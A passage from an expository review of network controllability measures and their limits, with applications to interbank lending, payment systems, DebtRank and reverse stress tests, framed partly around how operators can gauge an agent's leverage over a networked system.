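| Chain: 1→2→3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Star: 1→2, 1→3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| | 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/6 |
| | 3 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/6 |
| Isolated node 1, and 2→3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Zhang and colleagues tested control contribution on two artificial networks and two real ones, a citation network and a network of 1,318 firms linked by ownership. They took the top nodes from each of several rankings and calculated how much of the network those nodes could control together. Control contribution did best, followed by control capacity. In 100 further artificial networks of each type, it beat control range every time and control capacity on average.

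Ranking by outgoing links did worst, but this doesn't show that well-connected nodes are weak. Because driver nodes tend to have few links, Zhang and colleagues ranked nodes from the fewest links to the most, so this method picked nodes with hardly any way to influence others. The test also didn't include control centrality.

Control contribution suits an engineer who can install a limited number of controllers and wants them to cover as much of the network as possible. It is less suited to judging how much leverage an agent would have. In the chain, node 2 has a control contribution of zero because a smallest driver set would always use node 1 instead, but an agent with access to node 2 and not node 1 can still steer two thirds of the network.

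### Target control

All the measures so far concern the entire state, but hardly anyone who wants to influence a system cares about every node in it. In target control, only a chosen part of the state has to reach its intended values, and the rest may end up anywhere. The mathematical test is nearly the same as Kalman's. An extra matrix, T, picks out the target values, and the question is whether

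[TB, TAB, TA²B, …, TAᴺ⁻¹B]

has a rank equal to the number of targets. In the star, an input at the centre can't control the whole network, but it passes this test if the only target is node 3. It also passes for nodes 1 and 3 together, but not for nodes 2 and 3.

*Target control of complex networks* (2014) proves that in a directed tree, a network that branches outwards without rejoining, one node can control a set of targets if each lies at a different distance from it. Ramos and colleagues report that finding the fewest driver nodes for an arbitrary set of targets is NP-hard in general, meaning no known fast method solves every case, though the problem becomes manageable when there are few targets.

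Sometimes a node can control some of the targets but not all of them together, and more than one set of targets may be controllable. *Step-wise target controllability identifies dysregulated pathways of macrophage networks in multiple sclerosis* (2020) has the analyst rank the targets first. The algorithm then checks them in that order and returns the highest-ranking set that can be controlled. For the centre of the star, with node 3 ranked above node 2, it would return node 3.

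Full control is an extreme requirement. Someone who wants to cause harm may need to disturb only one important node, and someone who wants influence may need to affect only one quantity that others depend on. A star with a million outer nodes needs a million independent signals for full control, but a single signal at its centre moves every node. A high driver count therefore does not show that a network is safe from an agent with limited access.

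Controlling only some of a network's nodes also takes less effort than controlling all of them. In *Energy scaling of targeted optimal control of complex networks*, Klickstein, Shirin and Sorrentino (2017) kept the number of signals fixed and found that the control effort falls exponentially as the number of target nodes shrinks. An agent that could never supply the inputs for full control may easily supply enough to steer a few nodes.

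The choice of targets also affects which nodes matter. Sato (2025), in *Controllability Allocation Scores for Targeted Network Intervention*, divides a fixed budget of input among the available nodes so that controlling the targets takes as little effort as possible, or so that a given effort reaches as many target states as possible. A node's share of the budget is its score. Sato shows that aiming to control a few targets instead of the whole state can fundamentally change the best division. So a ranking that doesn't specify targets may mislead somebody worried about a particular outcome.

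### The leverage of one agent at one node

Of these measures, control centrality comes closest to the leverage of one agent at one node, because it describes what can be steered from that node alone. It comes closer still when restricted to the outcomes the operator cares about. Control capacity and control contribution depend on how useful a node would be to someone assembling a smallest driver set, which an agent with fixed permissions isn't doing.

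Even the restricted version doesn't measure the size of an effect. Suppose the only target is the average value across a star with a thousand outer nodes, and all the links have strength 1. An input at the centre can bring the average to any value. A large enough input at a single outer node can too, because that node is part of the average. Both pass the test with rank 1, although the centre affects a thousand other nodes and the outer node affects none.

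Control effort would distinguish powerful driver nodes from weak ones, but calculating it requires the link strengths and a time limit. Sato also warns that the usual effort-based scores for single nodes can be unreliable in large networks, because the matrices used to calculate them become nearly impossible to invert. Averages can also hide important differences. Richardson (2026), in *Persistent homology broadens the controllable subspace in human structural connectomes*, compared two ways of choosing driver nodes in brain networks. Their average control effort differed by only about 0.2%, but each was most efficient at reaching a different class of brain states.

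The leverage an agent gets from access to several nodes isn't the sum of their separate values. In the chain, an agent that already has node 1 gains no controllable dimensions from node 2. In the star, adding node 2 to node 1 turns partial control into full control. An operator therefore has to assess an agent's permissions together, including any it holds through other accounts.

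## Where the linear model departs from real systems

All of these measures rest on the linear model, which leaves out self-dynamics unless the map includes them, allows inputs of any size, assumes every node responds in proportion to its input, and treats the map as complete and constant. Researchers have challenged each of these assumptions. The dispute over self-dynamics began within weeks of the 2011 study. Including self-dynamics can change the driver count more than any detail of the wiring.

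### Self-dynamics

A node without self-dynamics keeps its value unless another node or an input changes it. Few real components behave like that. In *Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks*, Cowan, Chastain and colleagues (2011) point out that molecules break down, species die off at their own rates, and a neuron that receives no signals returns to its baseline. They also show that a network with no self-dynamics cannot settle back to rest after a disturbance, because if some of its patterns of change fade, others must grow.

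Cowan and colleagues therefore give each node a decay rate, p, which pulls its value back towards zero. In the wiring diagram, this is a link from the node to itself. The matching method can pair every node's sender with its own receiver, so every node is matched and N_D falls to 1, whatever the other links are.

The star with the links 1→2 and 1→3 shows how this works. Without self-dynamics it needed two signals. Give the outer nodes decay rates p₂ and p₃, and let one signal enter node 1 with strength 1. The columns of Kalman's matrix are:

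- B = (1, 0, 0)
- AB = (0, a₂₁, a₃₁)
- A²B = (0, −p₂a₂₁, −p₃a₃₁)

The determinant of a square matrix is a number that equals zero exactly when the columns are not independent. Here it is

a₂₁ · a₃₁ · (p₂ − p₃)

This determinant is nonzero whenever both links exist and the two decay rates differ, so one signal is enough. The outer nodes still receive the same history from node 1, but its effect fades faster in one than in the other, as it did in the bedroom with the draughty window. Giving node 1 a decay rate would not change the determinant.

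For larger networks, the proof starts by setting all the links between nodes to zero. This leaves Olshevsky's case of unlinked nodes, which one signal can control if it enters all of them and their decay rates differ. By Lin's theorem, almost every other choice of values then works too, including those with the links restored. Cowan and colleagues then show that the signal only has to enter a smallest set of nodes from which paths lead to all the others, which in the star is node 1 alone.

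*Controllability Metrics, Limitations and Algorithms for Complex Networks* (Pasqualetti, Zampieri and Bullo, 2013) states that if every node has a self-link and can reach every other node, almost any choice of link strengths makes the network controllable from any single node. Every node then has the same control centrality, so the measure can't show which nodes offer more leverage. More generally, once every node has its own independent self-link, a node's control centrality is the number of nodes it can reach, counting itself, which an operator could work out by following the arrows, without any control theory.

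Cowan and colleagues don't believe that one signal could run a real food web or power grid. They call that conclusion "neither reasonable nor practical" and present it as a reason to doubt this use of structural controllability. They accept the mathematics of the 2011 study and thank two of its authors for help with their argument. They also concede that leaving out self-dynamics is reasonable when the goal is to steer a network much faster than its nodes decay. But structural controllability treats every number as either zero or free, so it can't represent a decay rate that is merely small. Before doing the calculation, the analyst has to decide whether to include the self-links, and that decision largely determines the result.

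Liu and Barabási reply that the critics' result depends on the decay rates being independent, which is often unrealistic, and that identical rates leave N_D unchanged. They also cite 2015 work by Zhao and colleagues on the cases between these extremes. As more nodes receive identical self-links, N_D falls until half of the nodes have them, then rises back to its original value when all of them do. With three kinds of self-dynamics, N_D is lowest when each kind accounts for a third of the nodes.

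Controlling a star network with 100 outer nodes takes 100 signals if those nodes all decay at the same rate, 50 if half decay at one rate and half at another, and only one if each decays at a different rate. The wiring is the same in all three cases, so a driver count can reflect how similar the components are as much as how they are connected.

Neither side's assumption fits every network. An engineered system with thousands of identical devices may be close to the case Liu and Barabási defend, and an ecosystem is probably closer to the one their critics describe. But even identical devices age differently and carry different loads, so their rates are unlikely to match exactly. A very small mismatch is enough for the system to pass Kalman's test, but steering the devices separately then takes enormous inputs.

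### Control effort

Suppose both links in the three-node star have strength 1. The determinant is −1 if the outer nodes have decay rates of 1 and 2, but only −0.01 if the rates are 1 and 1.01. Both stars are controllable, but when the rates are nearly equal, AB and A²B point in almost opposite directions, so A²B adds almost no information beyond AB.

For example, raising node 2 to 1 while bringing the other two nodes back to zero takes 2AB + A²B when the rates are 1 and 2, but 101AB + 100A²B when they are 1 and 1.01. In the second case, almost all of the push cancels out, and only the small remainder separates the outer nodes.

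Researchers usually measure control effort as control energy, which is the squared input summed over time. Liu and Barabási note that it corresponds to physical energy only in some systems, such as certain electrical circuits. With unlimited time, the least control energy for this target is 18 when the star's rates are 1 and 2. When the rates are nearly matched, at 1 and 1.01, it is about 80,800, or about 4,500 times as much.

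Cowan and colleagues call such a system "almost uncontrollable", and argue that knowing this is more important than knowing whether a system is controllable. In practice, engineers treat almost uncontrollable states as uncontrollable, because reaching them would take excessive inputs. Continually correcting the input in response to measurements doesn't solve the problem, because the resulting control system would have a very small margin of stability and be sensitive to disturbances.

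Pasqualetti and colleagues give an example in which control energy grows exponentially with the length of a chain. The chain changes in discrete time steps, each link passes on half of what it receives, and the only input is at the first node. Setting the last of n nodes to 1 takes an input of 2ⁿ⁻¹, which means a control energy of 4ⁿ⁻¹. That is 16 for three nodes, about 262,000 for ten and about 3 × 10²⁹ for fifty. All three chains need only one driver node to be structurally controllable.

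They prove a similar result for stable networks whose links are equally strong in both directions. If the number of control nodes stays fixed while such a network grows, the energy needed to reach the hardest target state grows exponentially. To keep that energy constant, the number of control nodes must grow in proportion to the network. Liu and Barabási report that the maximum energy grows roughly as e^(N/N_D) when N_D of the N nodes receive inputs. Doubling the number of these driver nodes reduces this factor to its square root, so controlling a network through its smallest driver set is likely to take a lot of energy.

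But Ballotta and colleagues describe rings that someone can control from a single node with energy that stays below a fixed limit, however large the ring becomes. The links must be suitably stronger in one direction than in the other. So a large network with one accessible node isn't necessarily safe from control through that node, and the wiring diagram doesn't show whether it is.

The distance between driver and target nodes explains some of the variation in control energy. *Control Distance and Energy Scaling of Complex Networks* (2018) finds that when these nodes are chosen at random, the few targets farthest from any driver account for most of the energy. The energy also varies so much between choices of nodes that the average is a poor guide to any particular case. An operator would have to calculate the energy for the agent's actual access points and for the outcomes that matter.

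Controlling a network can take far more energy from one node than from another, even when both pass the structural test. In a 2024 study of 90-region human brain networks, summarised by Ballotta and colleagues, any one region was enough for structural control once the researchers had removed isolated regions. But the energy needed differed by orders of magnitude depending on the region. It was lowest for hubs within three steps of every other region and far higher for regions in the auditory and visual cortex, whose farthest region was up to five steps away.

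Driving more hubs was an inefficient way to reduce the energy further, because the brain's hubs are closely connected to one another and cover the outlying regions poorly. Driving a mixture of regions with few, moderate and many links worked better. When about 10% of the regions received inputs, every other region was one step away from one of them, and control took a comparable amount of energy to driving all 90. The best set of access points can therefore look quite different from the best single one.

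Liu and Barabási explain that reaching a target very quickly takes much more energy, and that allowing extra time reduces that energy only up to a point if the system keeps returning to rest. They also describe Sun and Motter's finding that computed control signals fail in practice when the number of inputs falls below a threshold, even in networks that pass Kalman's test.

Holding a state is harder than reaching it. Cowan and colleagues note that holding several quantities at chosen values requires at least as many independent inputs as quantities. In the star with decay rates of 1 and 2, if an input holds node 1 at 10, node 2 settles at 10 and node 3 at 5. One signal can bring the outer nodes to any pair of values for a moment, but it can only hold pairs in which node 2 is twice node 3. An agent that can steer a system to any state may therefore be able to hold it in only a few, though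 reaching a state briefly is enough for some kinds of harm.

Ballotta and colleagues report that, when the link strengths are known, finding the fewest nodes needed for a single change of state is much harder than finding the fewest needed for full control. A simple method that keeps adding the most useful node comes reasonably close to the smallest set for full control. But for a single change, under standard assumptions about computation, no fast method can guarantee even a rough approximation, and allowing a small error in the final state doesn't help. An operator who fears one particular outcome therefore can't rely on a fast algorithm to find the smallest combination of access points that could produce it.

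### Jiang and Lai's comparison of linear and nonlinear control

In a linear model, doubling an input doubles its effect. Real systems often have limits and thresholds, and some can settle into more than one state. If an ordinary disturbance pushes such a system past a tipping point, the system may move to a different state and stay there after the disturbance ends.

Jiang and Lai used 43 real maps of pollinators and plants to test whether the nodes that linear control favours also help reverse a collapse. In their model, pollinators and plants benefit each other, and if this benefit becomes too weak, every species falls almost to extinction. Strengthening the benefit again does not revive the network on its own, but can do so if someone also keeps one pollinator species at a fixed abundance.

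For each pollinator in turn, they held its abundance fixed, gradually strengthened the benefit from zero, and recorded the strength at which the whole network recovered. A pollinator that brought about recovery at a lower strength received a higher score:

importance = (γ_max − γ_i) / (γ_max − γ_min)

Here γ_i is the recovery point with pollinator i held fixed, and γ_max and γ_min are the highest and lowest recovery points in that network. The best pollinator scores 1 and the worst scores 0. For comparison, they also treated the same maps as linear networks and estimated each species' control capacity, which is the share of the smallest driver sets that include it.

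Pollinators with many links were generally better at restoring the network, but the linear ranking favoured those with few. The correlation between the two rankings was negative in most of the 43 networks and slightly positive in a few. The one network with a strong positive correlation had just six pollinator species, four of which appeared in every smallest driver set.

The same study found a similar contrast in the gene network of yeast. In an 81-gene part of the network, several genes could not restore activity even when the simulation held them at a high level. Yet these genes had an exceptionally high chance, in some cases above 80%, of belonging to a smallest driver set. Someone using the linear ranking would therefore have focused on genes that could not restore activity.

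This is strong evidence against using control capacity to find important nodes in those networks. It is weaker evidence against linear models in general, because control capacity doesn't measure a node's influence even in a linear system. Either control centrality or the effort needed to reach a healthy state by controlling one node would have been a fairer comparison. Jiang and Lai's objection that effort-based measures depend on the choice of driver set doesn't apply when the question is about a single given node.

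The comparison also covers only one task, reviving a collapsed network by holding one node fixed. Jiang and Lai acknowledge that this is a special kind of control and say they know of no general nonlinear method to use instead. All of their networks were ecological or genetic. Payment systems, power grids and data networks follow different equations, so the result doesn't show that hubs have the most leverage in those systems.

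A more recent simulation suggests that the answer also depends on how many nodes someone can reach. In *Flatness-based control of nonlinear complex networks*, Sendiña-Nadal, Leyva and colleagues (2026) simulated networks of 100 oscillators, some of them hubs, and tried to replace their chaotic motion with a regular rhythm. They added controllers from the most connected node to the least, in reverse, or at random, and averaged the results over 25 networks with five starting states each.

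With only a few controllers, choosing the hubs first brought the network closest to the intended rhythm. As the number of controllers grew, the differences between selection orders shrank and could reverse. Choosing the least connected nodes first consistently took the least energy, so ranking nodes by effect can give a different order from ranking them by energy, even in the same simulation.

When Sendiña-Nadal and colleagues controlled only 10 of the 100 nodes, the oscillators were mostly less synchronised with one another than they were with no control. The few controllers also needed more energy because they had to counteract the influence of many uncontrolled neighbours. Oscillators resemble electrical machines more than pollinators do, but the study used identical mathematical oscillators and did not model a grid.

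Linear methods have had some success in biology. *From Cancer Drivers to Cancer Keepers* (2025) describes a controllability analysis of human proteins that recovered a large proportion of the cancer genes and useful drug targets already known from experiments. But it warns that driver nodes found from wiring alone may have no functional relevance. They are useful only if they affect the conditions that separate a healthy stable state from a diseased one.

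### When a linear model is still sound

Many systems spend most of their time near an operating point, a state they stay in as long as their inputs stay at their normal settings. An example is a house at 20 degrees with the boiler at a steady output. Near that point, the curves that describe the system's behaviour look almost straight, so an analyst can linearise the system, which means replacing its true equations with linear ones.

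Liu and Barabási explain that if the linear version of a system is controllable at an operating point, then under standard mathematical conditions the original system is controllable in some region around that point, using inputs close to their normal settings. The result doesn't give the size of that region. A similar result holds along a planned path, such as a rocket's ascent, although the linear equations then change over time as the rocket burns fuel.

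Researchers still use local linear models. *Habit learning is associated with efficiently controlled network dynamics* (2025), a study of macaques, linearises brain activity around its current operating point and calculates the control energy of moving from one state to another. It treats every node as a driver node, so it doesn't need to find a smallest driver set. Calculating this energy is a safer use of a linear model than asking whether a few nodes could steer the whole brain to any state.

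A linear model of infrastructure is most defensible when an agent makes small adjustments around normal operation, and least reliable for disruption, which by definition takes the system outside its normal working range. An analysis that predicts an agent's routine corrections well may therefore predict poorly the damage that the same agent could do.

The linear test can also miss control that exists. Liu and Barabási give the example of a car whose driver can steer and move forwards or backwards. Drivers can shift a car sideways into a tight parking space by steering, moving, steering back and reversing. But if we linearise the equations around a stationary car with its wheels straight, the driver seems able to change only the wheel angle and the car's position along the road, not its heading or sideways position. An agent might likewise combine permitted actions to produce a change that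 none of them produces alone, even though a linear analysis rules it out.

The opposite error is possible too. Consider a two-node network in which an input changes node 2, and node 1 changes at a rate equal to the square of node 2's value:

dx₁/dt = x₂² and dx₂/dt = u

In a system where node 1 changes at a rate equal to the square of node 2's state, the wiring diagram is a two-node chain, so the system passes the structural test. But node 1 can never fall, because a square is never negative. The wiring diagram shows that node 2 influences node 1, but not that it can only push node 1 upward.

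Wang, Lai and colleagues (2011), in *Controllability of Complex Networks with Nonlinear Dynamics*, tried to extend linear control to distant states by linearising repeatedly while moving through a series of nearby states. They concluded that a single driver node can control a network of any layout if all links run in both directions and one number describes each node. *Comment on "Controllability of Complex Networks with Nonlinear Dynamics"* (Sun, Cornelius and colleagues, 2011) showed that this fails even for some two-node networks.

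Moving a system to a nearby state may require taking it through distant ones. Suppose that node 1 drives node 2, so that node 2 rises while node 1 is positive and falls while node 1 is negative. Node 1 starts at 5. To lower node 2 by even 0.01 and finish with node 1 back at 5, we have to take node 1 below zero and then return it. A linear approximation that is accurate only when node 1 is close to 5 cannot describe that path.

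Sun and colleagues prove that this happens almost everywhere in a linear system when at least one node has no direct input. Operating points are an exception, so linearising around them remains sound. Lai co-wrote the paper they criticised and later, with Jiang, the 2019 comparison that questions linear controllability.

### Nonlinear alternatives

No method for nonlinear systems is as general as Kalman's test is for linear ones. For some kinds of nonlinear system, mathematicians can calculate which new directions of movement arise from combining the available inputs, such as when a driver combines steering with driving forward and backward to move a car sideways into a parking space. But these calculations need the system's equations, and Liu and Barabási expect that for complex networks they will usually establish only properties weaker than full controllability.

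Most other methods do not aim to reach every state. One approach is to push the system into the set of states from which it will settle into a desired stable state without further control. Cornelius, Kath and Motter developed a method for finding such pushes. According to Sun and colleagues, it can account for limits on which nodes someone may change, in which direction and by how much.

This is closer to a practical idea of leverage than full controllability is. It also suggests how limited access might cause lasting harm, because a system that has crossed into the wrong region will move to a bad stable state without further input. But the method needs a good nonlinear model, which an operator may not have.

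Pinning control imposes a chosen pattern of behaviour on some nodes and relies on their links to bring the others into line. Sendiña-Nadal and colleagues cite work on this method which found that choosing well-connected nodes helps when someone can control only a few, while choosing nodes with few links may be better when they can control many. Sendiña-Nadal's team reached a similar conclusion with its own method, flatness-based control, which uses each oscillator's equations to work out which of its variables to measure and which to change.

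Jiang and Lai list two further approaches. In one, the controller switches a system between the stable states it already has. The other, feedback vertex set control, also starts from the wiring diagram and identifies a set of nodes whose removal would leave no closed loops, because loops allow a network to sustain different patterns of behaviour. In the three-node ring, any one node is enough. This method aims to steer the system to its natural long-term behaviours rather than to every possible state, so the nodes it identifies may differ from the driver nodes.

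### Missing links, changing links and limited inputs

Even a good model of the nodes' behaviour needs an accurate map of their connections. Liu and Barabási cite estimates that maps of protein interactions in human cells cover less than 20% of potential interactions. They think communication systems may be easier to map, but the equations describing their behaviour are often unknown.

Missing links can make an agent look less powerful than it is. Suppose an operator's map shows the star 1→2 and 1→3 but omits a real link 2→3. Without self-dynamics, node 1 can steer only two dimensions of the state on the map, but all three in the real network, through the path 1→2→3. Adding a link never increases N_D and never reduces any node's control centrality, so a map that includes links that don't exist can make an agent look more powerful than it is.

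Maps can also leave out a direction of influence. Cowan and colleagues note that the food webs in the 2011 study recorded each feeding relationship as a single link, although predators and prey affect each other's numbers. A single link is enough to record who eats whom, but not to map influence. Someone who reuses a diagram drawn for another purpose, such as one showing which computers send data to which, could make the same mistake.

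Another choice is whether the state belongs to the nodes or the links. In a communication network, a node can send different messages along different links. Liu and Barabási describe a model by Nepusz and Vicsek that attaches the changing numbers to the links. In this model, a driver node can control each of its outgoing links separately, so the star needs only one driver node, its centre, rather than the two it needs in the usual model. The model also reverses the usual result about hubs, even when the map is the same. Its driver nodes tend to be hubs with many outgoing links, and networks with hubs need fewer driver nodes than more even networks.

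Uncertain link strengths cause a different problem. The colouring game for strong structural controllability gives a partial guarantee as well as a yes or no. Ballotta and colleagues explain that the inputs can steer at least as many dimensions as there are black nodes at the end of the game, whatever the nonzero link strengths are. This minimum is useful to an engineer who needs control to work, but someone trying to limit an agent needs to know the most it might be able to steer. Control centrality provides that maximum for a linear model if the map is complete, including any self-links.

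Links may also change while someone is trying to use them. Suppose in the chain 1→2→3, the link 2→3 works only in the morning and the link 1→2 only in the afternoon. A signal that enters node 1 at noon can't affect node 3 until the next morning, and by then node 2 may have returned to its resting value. A map that combines both periods shows an ordinary chain, without this delay. *Control of Dynamics in Brain Networks* (2017) cites an extension of structural controllability that can be used to calculate how many nodes must receive inputs when links change over time. To use it, an analyst needs to know how the links change as well as where they are.

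Real inputs have limits that the linear model leaves out. A heater can't cool a room, and a valve can't open beyond its maximum. For example, suppose every node in a three-node chain has a decay rate of 1 and each link has a strength of one half. If all the nodes start at zero and the input at node 1 never exceeds 1, then node 1 can't rise above 1, node 2 can't rise above one half, and node 3 can't rise above one quarter. The chain still passes Kalman's test because the test puts no limit on the input.

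Coordination is another limit. *From Cancer Drivers to Cancer Keepers* points out that structural controllability requires someone to manipulate every node in a driver set together, which current gene-editing technology can't do at dozens of sites in living cells. This may be easier for software agents in a network of remotely operated devices, since a program can send many commands at nearly the same moment.

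Finally, steering a system requires information about its state. Cowan and colleagues note that controllers can rarely measure all of it and have to estimate the rest. Sendiña-Nadal and colleagues controlled pairs of oscillators while measuring only one in each pair, which halved the number of measuring points. Control was generally less accurate and worked under a narrower range of conditions. When the links were weak, the control signals had to be so large that some simulations ran out of control. An agent's permission to read data can therefore affect how well it can steer a system, even if its permission to send commands stays the same.

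## What the method finds in financial networks

Data on loans between banks show who owes money to whom, but not how one bank influences another. To treat a loan as a link, an analyst has to assume what it makes one of the two banks do, and different assumptions can produce different driver nodes from the same loans.

### Turning loans and payments into influence

In an interbank lending network, the nodes are banks and the links are the loans between them. A node's state can be the bank's willingness to lend. A bank that has trouble borrowing will probably lend less to others, so influence runs from lender to borrower.

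Another choice is each bank's equity, which is what it owns minus what it owes. The arrow then points the other way, from borrower to lender, because a borrower's trouble lowers the value of its lenders' loans. Grigat and Caccioli (2017), in *Reverse stress testing interbank networks*, model these losses and note that modelling lenders' refusal to renew loans would mean transposing the model's table of link strengths, which reverses every arrow.

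The same loans can produce different lists of drivers, depending on which kind of trouble the analyst is studying. Suppose bank 1 has lent to banks 2 and 3. If the state is willingness to lend, the network is the star 1→2, 1→3, and bank 1 belongs to every smallest driver set. If the state is equity, the links are reversed, and the only smallest driver set is banks 2 and 3. Both networks need two signals, because reversing every link leaves the size of a maximum matching unchanged.

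In a large payment system, the nodes are banks and other participants, the links are payments, and the state is how promptly each participant pays. Banks use the money they receive to make their own payments. The value of a day's payments is typically orders of magnitude larger than the money available at any moment, so one late payer can delay many others. The analyst assumes that one bank influences another in proportion to the value it sends. This is plausible if the receiving bank is short of cash, but a bank with ample reserves can pay on time even when incoming payments are late.

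The driver count in these models also depends on the choice of self-dynamics. If every bank that became cautious returned to its usual behaviour at its own rate, the count would fall to one.

### Drivers in payment and lending networks

In a 2013 commentary, three researchers applied the method to TARGET2, the European system for large payments between banks. They compared driver status with feedback centrality, which rates a participant highly if other important participants depend on it. They found no evident correlation between the two in a network of 691 participants, but they showed this only in a diagram and gave no correlation coefficient.

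The shape of the network makes the result less surprising. A few participants only send money, a core of banks circulates it, and a large group only receives it. The participants that only send are all drivers, and some of those that only receive may be drivers too, as surplus end points. The commentary's comparison of drivers to small cogs that can move a whole clock fits some of the participants that send money, but not those that only receive it.

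The same researchers examined e-MID, an Italian electronic market for loans between banks, from 1999 to 2009. Drivers consistently had fewer links than the average bank. In the early 2000s, only 10–25% of the top lenders were drivers. That share rose quickly at the start of the global financial crisis, when total lending fell abruptly, but stayed well below 100%.

That rise may have occurred because some top lenders stopped borrowing as the market shrank during the crisis. Losing their incoming links would have made them drivers automatically, even if they were lending less than before, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean they gained power.

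Zhi, Ouyang and Xue (2022), in *A research on driver nodes identification in Chinese interbank networks*, studied lending between Chinese banks from 2008 to 2014. They too found that the drivers were often neither the largest banks nor the best connected. They also found that drivers had higher control centrality, which they present as validation.

This suggests that many of the Chinese drivers were upstream of other banks and not dead ends. But both measures come from the same lending map and linear model, so they can agree and both be wrong if the map leaves out an important relationship or banks don't respond to loans as the model assumes.

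The Italian and Chinese results both show drivers among less connected banks, but this agreement doesn't establish that such banks hold unusual power over a market, because the method tends to pick nodes with few incoming links whatever the network represents.

Researchers disagree about how soon supervisors could use these results. Zhi and colleagues say their conclusions can help authorities decide which institutions to supervise or control. According to the 2013 commentary, the theory was probably not yet ready for designing policy. *Network models of financial systemic risk* (2017) describes three steps for research on systemic risk, the risk that a large part of the financial system fails: modelling how trouble spreads, forecasting it and controlling it. It places most of the work it reviews at the modelling step.

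### A list that depends on the time window

Interbank loans begin and end, so an analyst mapping the network has to choose a period and draw a link for each loan made within it. Delpini, Battiston and colleagues (2013), in *Evolution of Controllability in Interbank Networks*, examined a market at several time scales and found "a scale-free decay of the fraction of drivers with increasing time resolution". Scale-free means that multiplying the resolution by a given amount always changes the share of drivers by the same factor, so no time scale is the natural one to use. They conclude that policies have to match the time scale to work.

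The share of banks that are drivers can depend on the length of the time window. Suppose bank 1 lends to bank 2 on Monday, and bank 2 lends to bank 3 on Tuesday. If the state is each bank's willingness to lend, and each map includes only the banks active during its window, each day's map has one driver among two banks. The map for both days is a chain with one driver among three banks, so the share falls from a half to a third.

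Now suppose bank 1 makes both loans. Each day's map still has one driver among two banks, but the two-day map is a star with two drivers among three banks, so this time the longer window raises the share of drivers from one half to two thirds.

The window affects which banks are drivers as well as how many. In the chain, bank 2 is the only driver on Tuesday, but it isn't in any smallest driver set for the two days combined. A supervisor who restricted access to bank 2 based on Tuesday's map would find it missing from the list of drivers a week later, even though only the window had changed.

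Other features of lending markets make a fixed list of drivers harder to defend. *Discovering SIFIs in Interbank Communities* found that banks in e-MID formed groups that traded mainly among themselves, but that the network had no persistent structure over time. *Loan maturity aggregation in interbank lending networks obscures mesoscale structure* (Van Soom, van den Heuvel and colleagues, 2019) found that combining Russian loans of all maturities (times until repayment) in one map consistently hid structure. The most informative division was somewhere between combining all the maturities and separating each one. A list of drivers therefore needs to state the period and type of loan it covers, and an expiry date would be sensible too.

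### How DebtRank measures losses

DebtRank scores an institution by the share of the network's total economic value that its distress or default could affect (Battiston, Puliga and colleagues, *DebtRank*, 2012). A score of 0.5 means that half of that value could be affected.

*DebtRank* (Bardoscia, Battiston and colleagues, 2015) derives a similar measure from balance sheets. It assumes that when a borrower loses some percentage of its equity, its lenders immediately write down their loans to it by the same percentage. This reduces the lenders' own equity, so the institutions that lent to them write down those loans in turn.

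Suppose bank 2 has lent 50 to bank 1, bank 3 has lent 80 to bank 2, and each bank has equity of 100. If bank 1 loses 20% of its equity, bank 2 writes its loan down by 20%, which costs it 10. Bank 2 has then lost 10% of its equity, so bank 3 writes its loan down by 10% and loses 8. If bank 2 had equity of only 20, it would lose half of it and bank 3 would lose 40, even though the links between the banks are the same.

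The ratio of a loan to the lender's equity therefore determines how strongly trouble spreads. Finance researchers call this ratio interbank leverage, which is different from the leverage an agent might have over a system. The largest eigenvalue of the table of these ratios summarises how much a shock grows or shrinks as it goes round the network. The shock fades if this eigenvalue is below 1, and grows until at least one bank defaults if it is above 1.

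Battiston and colleagues applied DebtRank to 22 institutions that received large emergency loans from the US central bank between 2008 and 2010. The average score rose from 0.08 early in the crisis to 0.52 at its peak. By then, many of the institutions could each affect more than 70% of the network's value while holding less than 10% of its assets. The correlation between institutions' scores and their assets was always below 0.4, so DebtRank, like driver status, isn't simply a measure of size.

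Battiston and colleagues used a single map of the institutions' shareholdings in one another, from the end of 2007. The scores rose because the institutions' market values had changed, leaving them less able to absorb losses. Structural controllability, which depends only on which institutions are linked, would have found the same drivers throughout. It would probably also have found that any one of the 22 institutions could steer the rest, since 58% of all possible links were present and every institution could reach every other.

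These numbers have large uncertainties. The debts between the institutions were confidential, so Battiston and colleagues used shareholdings as a stand-in, and they advise caution about the results. Their method also lets each institution pass on distress only once. Bardoscia and colleagues show that this can seriously underestimate losses when loans form loops, because a small shock that an institution passes on may come back to it much larger, and the institution does not pass on the larger shock. Their own version, applied to 183 European banks, produced losses 1.3 to 1.7 times as large as those from the original method.

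An additional loan also affects DebtRank and a maximum matching differently. In a loss model, an extra loan can let losses spread by a new route, but it can also divide the same loss among more lenders. In *Mapping Systemic Risk*, Smerlak, Stoll and colleagues (2015) calculated where one effect outweighs the other in a simplified lending market. For one set of interest rates and reserves, a single bank's loss could make its neighbours fail if banks had fewer than about ten creditors each. A driver count can't show this threshold, because adding a link among the same banks never raises the count.

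### Reverse stress tests

An ordinary stress test starts with a shock, such as a fall in house prices, and calculates the losses. A reverse stress test starts with a loss and looks for shocks that would cause it. Grigat and Caccioli developed one for a network of 44 European banks. Their model is:

h(t) = βΛh(t − 1) + u(t)

Here h lists the share of its original equity that each bank has lost, and u lists the shocks from outside the interbank market. Λ contains the ratios of loans to lenders' equity, and β sets how strongly losses pass between banks. This is a linear control model in discrete time. Every bank has its own input, so the number of drivers is already fixed. Grigat and Caccioli instead study the control effort, which here is the smallest sequence of shocks that leaves every bank with at least a chosen loss. They measure the size of a sequence by summing the squared changes in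 the shocks from one step to the next.

If all the banks are identical, the answer for two time steps is simple. Let λ be the factor by which losses grow at each round, and ℓ the chosen loss. The smallest possible cost is then

K = ℓ² / ((1 + λ)² + 1)

K is about 0.31ℓ² when λ is 0.5 and about 0.14ℓ², less than half as much, when λ is 1.5. The relative gap grows much larger over longer periods, because K falls exponentially with time if λ is above 1 but only in inverse proportion to time if λ is below 1.

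Real banks differ, so the smallest damaging shock falls more heavily on some than on others. Grigat and Caccioli rank banks by their share of it. When they set the model to amplify losses strongly, shocking only the five highest-ranked banks caused about 70% as much loss as shocking all 44. When losses faded from round to round, many more banks had to come under stress before the system suffered significant losses. The danger can therefore become more or less concentrated as market conditions change, even if nobody makes or repays a loan.

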